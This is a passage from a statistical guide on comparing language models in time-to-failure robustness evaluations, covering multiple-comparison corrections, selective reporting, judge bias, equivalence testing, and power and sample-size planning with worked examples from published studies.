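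The two pairs that were no longer significant after correction had p-values of 0.009 and 0.010, above the corrected cut-off of 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. In one of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1 led Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by 3.67 percentage points, or 55 questions. The same Mistral model's lead over Yi-6B was only slightly larger, at 3.81 points or 57 questions, but it also had a smaller standard error and remained significant. However, a second reasonable analysis of the same data gave the lead over Yi-6B a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off.

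Two of the differences lost significance after correction for the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes describes them as indistinguishable from noise, but they could still be real. Fifteen tests of equal models would produce 0.75 false positives on average, and he found five significant pairs before the correction, so some of the differences are probably real. The correction only means that we can't say which ones with the usual confidence. Anyone could check the doubtful pairs, because the public data contain the models' answers to the 10,535 questions he left out.

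Correction matters much less when the gaps are large. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 differences remain significant after a more lenient correction, which controls the expected share of false positives. The two exceptions are between models next to each other in the ranking, with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points.

### Why the same rates apply to log-rank tests

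Mandujano Reyes analyses accuracy scores, without failure times or censoring. The argument also applies to the log-rank test because that test produces a number for each model, the difference between its observed and expected failures. These differences are correlated because all groups share the same risk set at each event time, as *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) notes for patients.

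If all models have the same survival curve, number of runs and rate of censoring, the differences between their observed and expected failures all have the same variance $v$, and every two of them have the same covariance $c$. The comparisons of A with B and A with C then each have variance $2(v-c)$, and their covariance is $v-c$, so their correlation is again 1/2. A log-rank test for one pair calculates expected failures from only those two models instead of all $K$, but this makes little difference if there are many failures.

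The table assumes that each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it can be far off when there are few failures. In the earlier example with 20 runs per model and four failures in total, the chi-square version had a rate of 10.6%. Shared prompts usually lower the rate. With one run per prompt and model, the ordinary log-rank test is too cautious, so the rates in the table are somewhat too high.

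### Comparisons that no table shows

Topol compares three pairs of models, both overall and in three prompt categories, and marks six of the 12 tests as significant. If the three models were equally robust and each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be between 32% and 46%. The lower figure ($1-0.88^3$) counts only the three categories, which use separate prompts and each have a 12% chance of at least one false positive. The upper figure treats all 12 tests as independent.

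Phi-3 Mini is clearly weaker than the other two models, so the main risk of a false positive is in comparing Llama 3.2 with Qwen 3. Topol tests this pair four times and finds one significant difference, in General Harm. If the two models were equal, four accurate tests would produce at least one such result 14% to 19% of the time.

Evaluators make many other choices that a results table doesn't reveal. The table counts the options in a study like Topol's. All of them appear in his paper except RMST:

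| Choice | Options | Possible tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of models | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts: all of them, or one of three categories | 4 | 12 |
| Failure: partial or full compliance, or full compliance only | 2 | 24 |
| Horizon: 5 or 10 attempts | 2 | 48 |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-Next 80B | 2 | 96 |
| Method: log-rank test or RMST | 2 | 192 |

Nothing in the paper suggests that Topol ran the other 180 tests. He tried both judges on a separate set of labelled answers and kept the one that agreed with people more often. That is a good way to choose a judge because it doesn't involve the comparison between models, as picking the judge that gives the clearest ranking would.

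The 192 tests overlap so much that the independence formula is useless for them, but even closely related options add false positives. Suppose half of all failures happen within the first five attempts. An evaluator who calculates the log-rank test at both horizons and reports the smaller p-value will find a difference between two equal models about 8% of the time. (Checking results while data are still coming in causes the same problem.)

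Adding prompts or system settings to the comparison makes the number of pairs grow quickly. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

Dropping models from the report also hides comparisons. Suppose a team tests nine equally robust models and publishes only the best, the worst and one from the middle. A reader who sees three models would expect a 12% chance of a false difference. The actual chance is 57%, because the best and worst models have the largest gap of all 36 pairs tested.

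*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models by accuracy and highlights only the differences between the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. It rightly corrects for all 36 pairs, because the software tested all of them. After the correction, three of the eight highlighted differences are not significant.

It's hard to know how often AI evaluators leave comparisons out. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggests a similar survey in machine learning. It also recommends a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers report the result for every reasonable combination of choices. For a comparison of models, this could mean publishing all 192 results. Readers could then see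 whether a difference appears under most of the choices or only a few, although this wouldn't control the error rate.

### Testing only the best model against the worst

An evaluator might look at nine survival curves, pick the highest and lowest, and run a single log-rank test on those two models. This seems to need no correction because it is only one test.

An evaluator who sees the results and then tests only the best model against the worst has already made 36 comparisons by eye. If the results are equally precise for every model, the gap between the best and the worst is significant whenever any gap is. For nine models that don't really differ, this single test therefore has a false-positive rate of 57%, the same as running all 36 tests. To bring the rate back to 5%, the evaluator would need a p-value below about 0.002. The course notes similarly warn against selecting the most different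 groups after seeing the data.

The false-positive rate stays at 5% if the evaluator chooses the two models before seeing any results, for instance because one is the current product and the other its planned replacement. Choosing them afterwards raises the rate, even if the data and p-value are identical, because other pairs could have been reported instead. An evaluator who chose the pair afterwards can retest the two models on new prompts, and that single comparison needs no correction for the original 36 comparisons.

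### Bias in the measurement

All these calculations assume that the models are equal on the recorded measure and look different only by chance. A biased judge creates a difference that isn't due to chance, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove it.

In the earlier example, a judge's false alarms made two perfectly safe models appear to fail on about 10% and 26% of prompts within ten attempts. With 200 prompts per model, the log-rank test would typically give a p-value of about 0.00001. The difference would still be significant even if the evaluator divided the 0.05 cut-off by 780 to correct for every pair in Arawjo's example. Using more prompts would make the p-value even smaller, but it wouldn't change the false-positive rate from chance alone.

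A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still produce false positives. Arawjo simulated tests on uncorrected judge scores and found that, for ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most of the usual measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores contain little noise. For yes-or-no verdicts, which time-to-failure studies normally use, higher agreement reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them.

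He proposes having people label a random sample of the answers, estimating the judge's bias from that sample, and correcting the test for it. His software does this for nine standard tests, but not for the log-rank test. Evaluators who compare survival curves would have to adapt the method themselves or have people check the flagged answers.

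## Correcting for multiple comparisons

A correction for multiple comparisons lowers the cut-off for each p-value to limit the error rate across a whole family of tests. Evaluators first have to decide which tests make up the family, and this often affects the result more than the choice of procedure. The simplest procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 tests, so the cut-off is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, but comparing one new model with the other eight takes only 8 tests, so the cut-off is 0.05/8, or 0.00625.

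### Choosing the family

The family should contain every test that could have led to the claim. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) group their tests this way in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, which looks for signs of unwritten reasoning in two versions of a small language model. The 16 tests of their main claims share one correction. Another 24 tests, which check whether the main result still holds when one measurement is left out, form a separate family.

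If evaluators want to know which of nine models differ from each other, the family is all 36 pairs. A ranking also needs all 36, even if the report shows only the eight comparisons between neighbouring models, because the results determine which models are neighbours. If the question is how a new model compares with the others, the family is the eight pairs that include it, as long as nobody draws conclusions from the other 28.

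Some claims need no correction even though they involve many tests. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model outlasts all eight of its rivals, and all eight tests favour it at the 0.05 level. If the claim is wrong, some rival is at least as robust as the new model, and the test against that rival gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. The weaker claim that the new model outlasts at least one rival does need a correction, because a false positive in any of the eight tests would be enough to support it.

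### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Under the *Bonferroni* procedure, a difference counts as significant when its p-value is at or below $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so it is at most 5% however the tests are correlated.

Sture Holm's procedure (1979) gives the same guarantee with less strict cut-offs:

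1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to $0.05/1$.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and declare differences only for the ones before it.

To see why this works, suppose that five of nine null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these five, it has rejected at most four others, so at least five tests remain and the cut-off is no higher than 0.05/5. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their five p-values to be 0.01 or less, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's procedure finds every difference that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

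Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's procedure (1995) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its cut-off, and declare differences for it and all the smaller ones.

If all models are equal, every declared difference is false, and limiting the false discovery rate to 5% is the same as limiting the family-wise error rate to 5%. The procedure becomes more lenient when there are more real differences. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but the proof doesn't cover comparing every pair of models. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any correlation, so it can be used for those comparisons. It divides every cut-off by $1 + 1/2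 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.8 for nine tests and 4.2 for 36.

### Topol's tests after correction

The table applies the last two procedures to Topol's nine category-level tests:

| Category | Pair | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini | <0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Misinformation | Phi-3 Mini, Qwen 3 | <0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
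| General Harm | Phi-3 Mini, Qwen 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| General Harm | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 | 0.0373 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| General Harm | Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini | 0.0633 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Illegal activities | Phi-3 Mini, Qwen 3 | 0.0751 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| Illegal activities | Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini | 0.0759 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
| Misinformation | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 | 0.3047 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
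| Illegal activities | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 | 0.9855 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Four p-values are below 0.05, and three of them survive either method. They would survive Benjamini-Yekutieli too. The fourth, the difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 in General Harm, fails by a wide margin. Software often reports *adjusted p-values*, which readers can compare with 0.05 directly. For this pair, Holm multiplies 0.0373 by 6 and gets 0.22, while Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies it by 9/4 and gets 0.084. (The exact test, which suits four failures better, put the p-value above 0.1 before any correction.)

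Adding Topol's three tests on all 60 prompts makes a family of twelve. Six are significant without correction and five after correction by either method, and the same General Harm result loses significance. In the larger family, Holm's cut-off for this result falls from 0.0083 to 0.0071, but the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off rises from 0.0222 to 0.025 because two of the three added tests show very clear differences.

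An evaluator could exploit this by adding tests with obvious results, for instance by including some very weak models. Adding eleven such tests to the original nine would raise the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off to 0.0375 and make 0.0373 significant. Under Holm, a smaller family can also make 0.0373 significant. If Topol had planned to compare only Qwen 3 with each of the other two models, and only on General Harm, the two p-values would be 0.0003 and 0.0373, and both would pass their cut-offs of 0.025 and 0.05. He tested every pair in every category, so the family of nine fits what he did.

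### Thirty-six pairs and three close neighbours

The ranking of nine models in *evalci* shows how much the choice of error rate can matter. It is based on published accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. These are the three pairs of neighbours that remained undistinguished after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs:

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Gap in percentage points | Approximate uncorrected p-value |
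|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 |

The last column comes from an ordinary comparison of two proportions. *evalci* shuffles labels at random instead, so its values differ slightly. It reports an adjusted p-value of 0.065 for all three pairs, because Holm's adjusted p-values cannot decrease from one pair to the next in the sorted list.

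The other 33 p-values are much smaller, so the cut-off for the smallest of these three is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, which it narrowly exceeds. Benjamini-Hochberg declares every pair different because the largest of all 36 p-values, 0.029, is below 0.05. If the three pairs were really equal, it would declare at least one false difference in about 14% of such studies. The false discovery rate would still be only about 0.4%, because the 33 real differences would far outnumber the false ones.

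Holm suits a leaderboard better because readers care about particular claims, such as which model is first. It also gives each model a range of ranks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o share ranks 1 and 2, Llama 3 405B is third, GPT-4 is fourth, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 share ranks 5 and 6, Mixtral is seventh, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B share ranks 8 and 9.

These ties may only reflect missing data. The models' answers to individual questions aren't public, so *evalci* had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test would probably distinguish the models in all three pairs if the correlation between their answers were at least about 0.1.

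The false discovery rate is a better target for screening, where researchers expect to recheck each finding. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* analyses 132 survival trials in mice and holds the false discovery rate to 5%. If none of the compounds worked, uncorrected tests at 0.05 would produce six or seven false positives on average. The false discovery rate similarly suits a team that searches hundreds of prompt categories for possible weaknesses.

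### Why a significant overall test is not enough

Some researchers first run a log-rank test on all $K$ groups and, if it is significant, test every pair at 0.05 without correction. Heo and Leon (2013), in *Comparison of Post Hoc Multiple Pairwise Testing Procedures*, recommend this for up to four groups.

With three models, pairwise tests need no further correction if they are run only after a significant overall test. If all three models are equal, the overall test is significant only 5% of the time. If one differs from the other two, only the pair of equal models can produce a false positive, and the test of that pair has a false-positive rate of 5%.

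With four models the guarantee no longer holds, because a real difference between some models can make the overall test significant even when others are equal. Suppose A and B are equally weak, and C and D are equally strong. The overall test will almost always be significant, and the chance of at least one false positive in the tests of A against B and C against D is then $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. If only one of the four models differs, the chance of at least one false difference among the other three is 12%.

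Heo and Leon's simulations don't show this problem because Heo and Leon calculate the family-wise error rate only when all groups are equal, and the overall test limits the rate in that case by design. They do report that the uncorrected procedure was not the best for the false discovery rate.

An example with 188 older patients with depression illustrates the procedures. The patients are in four groups defined by treatment and anxiety, and the event is remission. The overall test gives p = 0.0088, and the three smallest of the six pairwise p-values are 0.0019, 0.0113 and 0.0469. Without correction, all three differences are significant at the 0.05 level. Only the first remains significant under Bonferroni or Holm, although 0.0113 is just above Holm's second threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep the first two.

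*Closed testing* repairs the idea of an overall test. To declare that A and B differ, the evaluator has to reject every hypothesis that includes "A equals B", each at 0.05. With four models there are five of these:

- A and B are equal.
- A, B and C are equal.
- A, B and D are equal.
- All four are equal.
- A equals B, and C equals D.

In closed testing, a false positive requires the evaluator to reject the true pattern of equality among the models, which happens at most 5% of the time. With three models, the method is the same as Heo and Leon's procedure. However, the number of hypotheses grows from 14 for four models to 21,146 for nine.

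Juliet Shaffer (1986) modified Holm's procedure to divide 0.05 by the largest number of remaining null hypotheses that could all be true together, instead of by the number of tests left. If one pair among four groups differs, at most three of the other pairs can be equal. In the depression example, the cut-off for 0.0113 is therefore 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the evaluator gains a second finding. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. For Topol's nine tests, Shaffer's method raises the cut-off for the fourth p-value from 0.0083 to 0.01, which is still far below 0.0373.

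*Fixed-order testing* doesn't divide 0.05 among the tests. The evaluator lists the tests in order of importance before seeing any results, runs each one at 0.05, and stops at the first that isn't significant. The evaluator can get a false positive only by rejecting the first true null hypothesis on the list, which again happens at most 5% of the time. The disadvantage is that one unlucky result prevents the evaluator from running any later tests.

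This method works well for categories of prompts. A plan could compare two models on all prompts first and test separate categories only if that result is significant. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, the overall p-value was 0.48, so testing would have stopped before General Harm. If the plan had started with General Harm, its p-value of 0.0373 would have counted as significant, so the order must not depend on the results.

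### Procedures that use the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible correlation between tests. Comparisons that share a model have a known correlation of about 1/2, and a procedure that uses it can be slightly less strict. Logan, Wang and Zhang (2005) developed two such methods for log-rank tests. One calculates the cut-off from a multivariate normal distribution, and the other simulates the test statistics.

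In *Pairwise Multiple Comparison Adjustment Procedure for Survival Functions with Right-Censored Data*, Colak, Ozen and colleagues (2017) tested related methods on four equal groups, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting. Uncorrected log-rank tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive in 18.5% to 22% of the data sets. Bonferroni lowered this to about 4%, and Tukey's method, which uses the studentized range, lowered it to between 4.3% and 5%. Tukey's method had slightly more power than Bonferroni, 80.2% compared with 78.5%, when one group's hazard differed from the others' by a factor of 1.5.

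*Dunnett's method* does the same for comparisons with one reference model. Chen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Carcinogenesis Study with Right-Censored Survival Data*, deals with this design in animal experiments, where researchers compare several treatments with one control group. For nine models with equal numbers of runs and many failures, the cut-offs are as follows:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Using the correlation |
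|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 0.0014 | 0.0019 (Tukey) |
| One reference model | 8 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 (Dunnett) |

Comparing each model with one reference model, instead of comparing all pairs, raises the cut-off more than fourfold, while using the correlation raises it by only about a third. In simulations of four groups with 100 subjects each, *Beyond Bonferroni* (Dormuth, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also found higher power for comparisons with one reference group than for all pairs.

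They also tested the methods when hazards weren't proportional. The log-rank test with Bonferroni was the most powerful method under proportional hazards, but it lost most of its power when the hazards crossed. Their new procedures kept high power in both situations. They combine the ordinary log-rank test with one whose weight changes sign over time, and use the correlations between the results. The new procedures were more cautious than Bonferroni when all groups were equal, so using the correlations doesn't always make a procedure less strict. On seven groups of myeloma patients, which make 21 pairs, the log-rank test with Bonferroni found six differences and the new procedures found five. With only 50 subjects per group, one of the new procedures produced too many false positives, probably because it relies on a normal approximation. The versions based on resampling didn't have this problem.

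For language models, evaluators can get the correlation from the data by shuffling:

1. Compute the log-rank statistic for every pair of models.
2. Within each prompt, shuffle the model labels at random. Recompute the statistic for every pair and write down the largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The adjusted p-value for a pair is the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic is at least as big as that pair's real one.

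If all the models are equally robust and would lose runs in the same way, this shuffling keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% even with many ties, few failures and shared prompts. It is less reliable when one model is much weaker than the others, because the shuffles spread that model's failures over all of them. In Topol's General Harm category, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 have four failures between them, and Phi-3 Mini has ten. Shuffling all three together would give each pair about nine failures on average, so the shuffled statistics would be a poor guide for comparing Llama 3.2 with Qwen 3.

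Closed testing also solves this problem. The evaluator shuffles results among all three models to test whether they are equal, then between only two at a time to test each pair. Shuffling between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 gives an exact p-value of 0.125.

### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that corrections do more harm than good. They rest on the assumption that chance explains everything in the data, which few researchers believe. They reduce false positives only by missing more real effects, and they penalise researchers for asking more questions. If Topol had tested only General Harm prompts, the evidence on those prompts would have been the same, but the correction would have been milder.

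Part of this objection applies especially to language models. Nine models from different developers almost certainly don't have identical survival curves, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone collects data. But an evaluator who declares a difference also says which model is better. If two models are almost equal, a significant result is nearly as likely to favour the wrong one as the right one, and a correction also limits those mistakes.

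The objection that correction penalises researchers for asking more questions is fair when a study reports every comparison and presents them as leads to follow up, because readers can see how many tests were run. It is less convincing when the report highlights one result, because that result stands out only relative to the tests that came out differently. Publishing uncorrected p-values and intervals for all pairs, and correcting only the confirmatory claims, addresses most of Rothman's concerns.

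Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima propose a different remedy in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They recommend *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate towards the average of all of them. If model $j$ has an observed score $y_j$ with standard error $\sigma$, and the true scores vary between models with standard deviation $\tau$, the pooled estimate is

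$$\hat\theta_j = \bar y + B\,(y_j - \bar y), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Partial pooling shrinks all differences between models by the factor $B$ but their standard errors by only $\sqrt{B}$, so a difference has to be larger before its interval excludes zero. If half of the observed variance between models is noise, $B$ is 0.5, and the observed difference must reach $1.96/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 2.77, of its original standard errors. Tukey's method requires 3.10 for nine models. The strictness of partial pooling depends on how much the models really vary, so adding more models of the same kind doesn't make it stricter. If the models clearly differ, partial pooling changes the results little.

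Partial pooling needs enough models or categories to estimate $\tau$, and three is too few. It also assumes that nothing known beforehand sets one model apart from the rest. A model with an unusual weakness violates this assumption, and pooling would make the weakness look smaller. The method therefore seems more useful for comparing two models across dozens of prompt categories than for deciding whether one new model is dangerously weak.

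### When missing a weakness is the worse mistake

A correction also makes real weaknesses easier to miss. Suppose a new model is less robust than its predecessor, and a single uncorrected test would detect this with 80% power. With a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons, the power falls to 53%. With a correction for 36 pairwise comparisons, it falls to 35%. More runs can restore the power, but they add to the cost of the evaluation.

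An evaluator who wrongly reports a weakness wastes some money on further runs, but one who misses a real weakness may let an unsafe model be released. Claims that a model is safer than its rivals should therefore remain significant after a strict correction. When testing for weaknesses, evaluators can control the false discovery rate or even use uncorrected tests, then repeat the suspicious comparisons on new prompts. They should plan the most important comparison in advance as a separate test, so that it needs no correction.

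Correction benefits a developer who hopes to find no difference, because it raises p-values. Singh and colleagues tested their measure of hidden reasoning on simple tasks, such as a single multiplication, where the score should be close to zero. One of these eight control tests gave a score of 0.58 with p = 0.046, and Holm's procedure raised the p-value to 0.46. The result was then no longer significant, but Singh and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of equivalence. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.15, and the same model scored 1.41 on the problems that were supposed to require reasoning.

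*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on such a result. It measures whether 16 models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for, and correlates three scores for this with six standard benchmarks. Of the 36 correlations among all nine measures, 33 are significant both before correction and after Benjamini-Hochberg, but only 26 remain significant after Holm. One of the three scores, "recovery", covers useful suggestions made after the user has said that the task is finished. Three of its six correlations with the standard benchmarks remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg, and none do after Holm. Harfi and colleagues take this as support for their claim that recovery measures something the standard benchmarks don't.

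With 16 models, the three correlations that lose significance after the Holm correction must lie between about 0.50 and 0.65. They are moderately strong, but the study is too small to establish them under a strict correction. The paper has better evidence for the claim, because it also directly tests the difference between two average correlations. Recovery has an average correlation of 0.51 with the standard benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.83 with each other. The 95% interval for the gap, 0.08 to 0.57, excludes zero.

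To show that two models are about equally robust, evaluators need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the interval. These tests need no correction because both have to succeed, as in the claim about eight rivals.

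The data for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 on all 60 prompts show neither a difference in robustness (p = 0.48) nor equivalence within a margin of 5 percentage points. The models' failure rates differ by 3.3 points, and a rough 90% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 12 points if no prompt broke both models, and from −3 to 10 if two did.

A release decision usually needs only half of this, a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the new model could be worse than the old one by more than the margin. It uses only the unfavourable end of the interval. Suppose both models fail on 10% of prompts and the margin is 5 points. With 60 separate prompts per model, the new model's failure rate could still be up to 9 points higher, so the developer can't rule out a decline larger than the margin. With 600 prompts, the limit is just under 3 points, so the developer can. An ordinary test would find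 no significant difference in either case, and treating that result as a pass would reward developers for running small studies. A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring the developer to show that the new model is not worse by more than the margin.

For times to failure, evaluators can set the margin in turns and use the interval for the difference in RMST. They should add a second margin for the failure rate at the horizon, because two models with the same RMST can have very different failure rates, as models C and D did. The developer can claim that the new model is no worse only if it meets both requirements, so the second test needs no correction.

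## How many failures are needed, and when to stop

In the non-inferiority example, 60 prompts were too few to answer the question, but 600 were enough. For the log-rank test, the number of prompts matters only because more prompts usually produce more failures. A run that reaches the horizon stays in the "at risk" column throughout, but only the attempts at which some run fails add to the test statistic. If one model's hazard is twice the other's, a study with 1,000 prompts and 20 failures between the two models has about 34% power to detect the difference, while a study with 100 prompts and 100 failures has about 93%.

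### Schoenfeld's formula

The statistician David Schoenfeld worked out in 1981 how the log-rank statistic behaves when two groups really differ. If failures happen one at a time, each adds $p_1p_2$ to the variance, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' shares of the runs at risk. If these shares stay roughly constant, $D$ failures give a total variance of $p_1p_2D$. Under proportional hazards, the weaker model's surplus of failures is about $\ln(\mathrm{HR})$ times this variance, where HR is the hazard ratio. Dividing the surplus by its standard deviation gives the average value of the test statistic $Z$:

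$$\frac{\ln(\mathrm{HR})\;p_1p_2D}{\sqrt{p_1p_2D}} = \ln(\mathrm{HR})\sqrt{p_1p_2D}$$

$Z$ varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 1. For a cut-off of 0.05, $Z$ has to exceed $z_\alpha = 1.96$. To do so 80% of the time, its average must lie another $z_{power} = 0.84$ higher. Setting the average equal to the sum of the two and solving for $D$ gives

$$D = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{power})^2}{p_1p_2\,(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

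With equal groups and a hazard ratio of 2, this is $2.80^2/(0.25 \times 0.48)$, or 66 failures after rounding up. To convert failures into prompts, we divide by the average failure rate of the two models, then by two because both models answer every prompt:

| Tests, with Bonferroni correction | Failures per pair of models | Prompts if 30% of runs fail | Prompts if 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
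| 1 | 66 | 110 | 660 |
| 6 (all pairs of four models) | 101 | 169 | 1,010 |
| 36 (all pairs of nine models) | 136 | 227 | 1,360 |

Medical researchers do the same conversion. In *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, a heart-failure trial needs 1,156 events. About 54% of patients are expected to have one, so the trial needs roughly 2,140 patients.

The number of failures needed rises steeply as the difference in hazard shrinks. A hazard ratio of 3 requires 27 failures, 1.5 requires 191 and 1.25 requires 631. A judge's false alarms shrink the measured difference and so raise the number needed. In the earlier example, a 2% false-alarm rate shrank a fourfold difference in hazard to a twofold one, which raises the requirement from 17 recorded failures to 66. False alarms also make recorded failures accumulate faster, but the evaluator still needs about twice as many prompts.

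Unequal groups also require more failures. Comparing one model's results on 500 prompts with another's on 100 raises the requirement from 66 failures to 118. The formula is less accurate for unequal groups, too. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) checked it against data from a colon cancer trial. Power fell below the target when a third of the patients received the treatment and exceeded it when two thirds did.

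Recording when each run fails adds little power if hazards are proportional and few runs fail. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) derives the variance of the log hazard ratio for researchers who know only how many subjects failed by a fixed time, and shows that it reduces to Schoenfeld's when risks are low. By that formula, a study that ignores the times would need about 1% more failures for the same power if 30% of runs fail, 7% more if 60% fail and 50% more if 90% fail. The times help most when nearly every run fails or when the models differ in when they fail, as models A and B did.

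### Ten failures in a published comparison

Topol's comparison of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 on all 60 prompts is based on ten failures. If one model's hazard were twice the other's, $Z$ would average $0.693 \times \sqrt{2.5}$, or 1.10, and the test would have about 19% power. It would miss the difference about four times out of five, so the published p-value of 0.48 is weak evidence that the models are similar.

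Dividing $Z$ by $\sqrt{2.5}$ gives a rough estimate of the log hazard ratio, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 5.4. The data are therefore compatible with Llama 3.2's hazard being less than half of Qwen 3's or more than five times as high.

The exact paired test would do even worse. If no prompt made both models fail, the test would reach significance only if the same model failed first on at least nine of the ten prompts, which happens only about 10% of the time when the hazard ratio is 2. At the failure rate Topol observed, 10 in 120 runs, collecting 66 failures would take about 400 prompts.

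### Simulating the study before running it

ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, name two conditions for Schoenfeld's approximation: the hazard ratio must be close to 1, and the two groups' shares of the runs at risk must stay nearly constant. They find it adequate for ratios between 0.5 and 2 with equal groups. The formula also ignores ties and shared prompts, and it assumes proportional hazards.

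These omissions can matter a great deal. In the earlier mix of easily broken and resistant prompts, suppose model B is half as likely as model A to fail on each. With ten attempts, the two models together produce about 1.1 failures per prompt, so the formula gives 60 prompts as enough for 80% power. But the pooled hazard ratio falls over time. If each model got its own set of 60 prompts, the ordinary log-rank test would have only about 20% power, and it would need about 350 prompts per model to reach 80%. If both models get the same prompts and the test compares them prompt by prompt, about 70 are enough.

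An evaluator can find such numbers by simulating the study:

1. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting, such as one model being twice as likely to fail on each prompt.
2. Give every simulated prompt a difficulty, based on a small pilot study or on several plausible guesses, and derive both models' failure probabilities from it.
3. Generate the attempts up to the horizon, including false alarms and lost runs.
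4. Apply the planned test, with its correction for multiple comparisons, and note whether it finds a difference.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if the power is 80%.
6. Run the simulation again with two equally robust models to check that false positives stay at or below 5%.
7. Increase the number of prompts until the power is high enough.

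*A sample size planning approach* also starts from Schoenfeld's figure and uses simulation to increase it, but it requires the confidence interval to lie entirely above half of the important difference on the log scale, rather than just exclude zero. For a hazard ratio of 2, that takes about 262 failures instead of 66. This stricter requirement is sensible if the evaluator wants to claim that a difference is large enough to matter.

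The simulation should use the test that the evaluator intends to report, because tests that protect against non-proportional hazards need more events when hazards are in fact proportional. Royston and Parmar calculate that their joint test needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test in that case. For a hazard ratio of 0.75 and 90% power, the joint test needs 613 events and the log-rank test needs 509.

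### Adding prompts until a difference appears

An evaluator who gets a p-value of 0.08 after 100 prompts may be tempted to run another 50 and test again. If the second result is significant, the evaluator stops, and if not, there's always another batch. Every new test is another chance of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the probability of at least one significant result when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at 0.05 after each equal batch of data:

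| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited testing the chance approaches 100%. The increase is slower than for independent tests because each test reuses all the earlier data.

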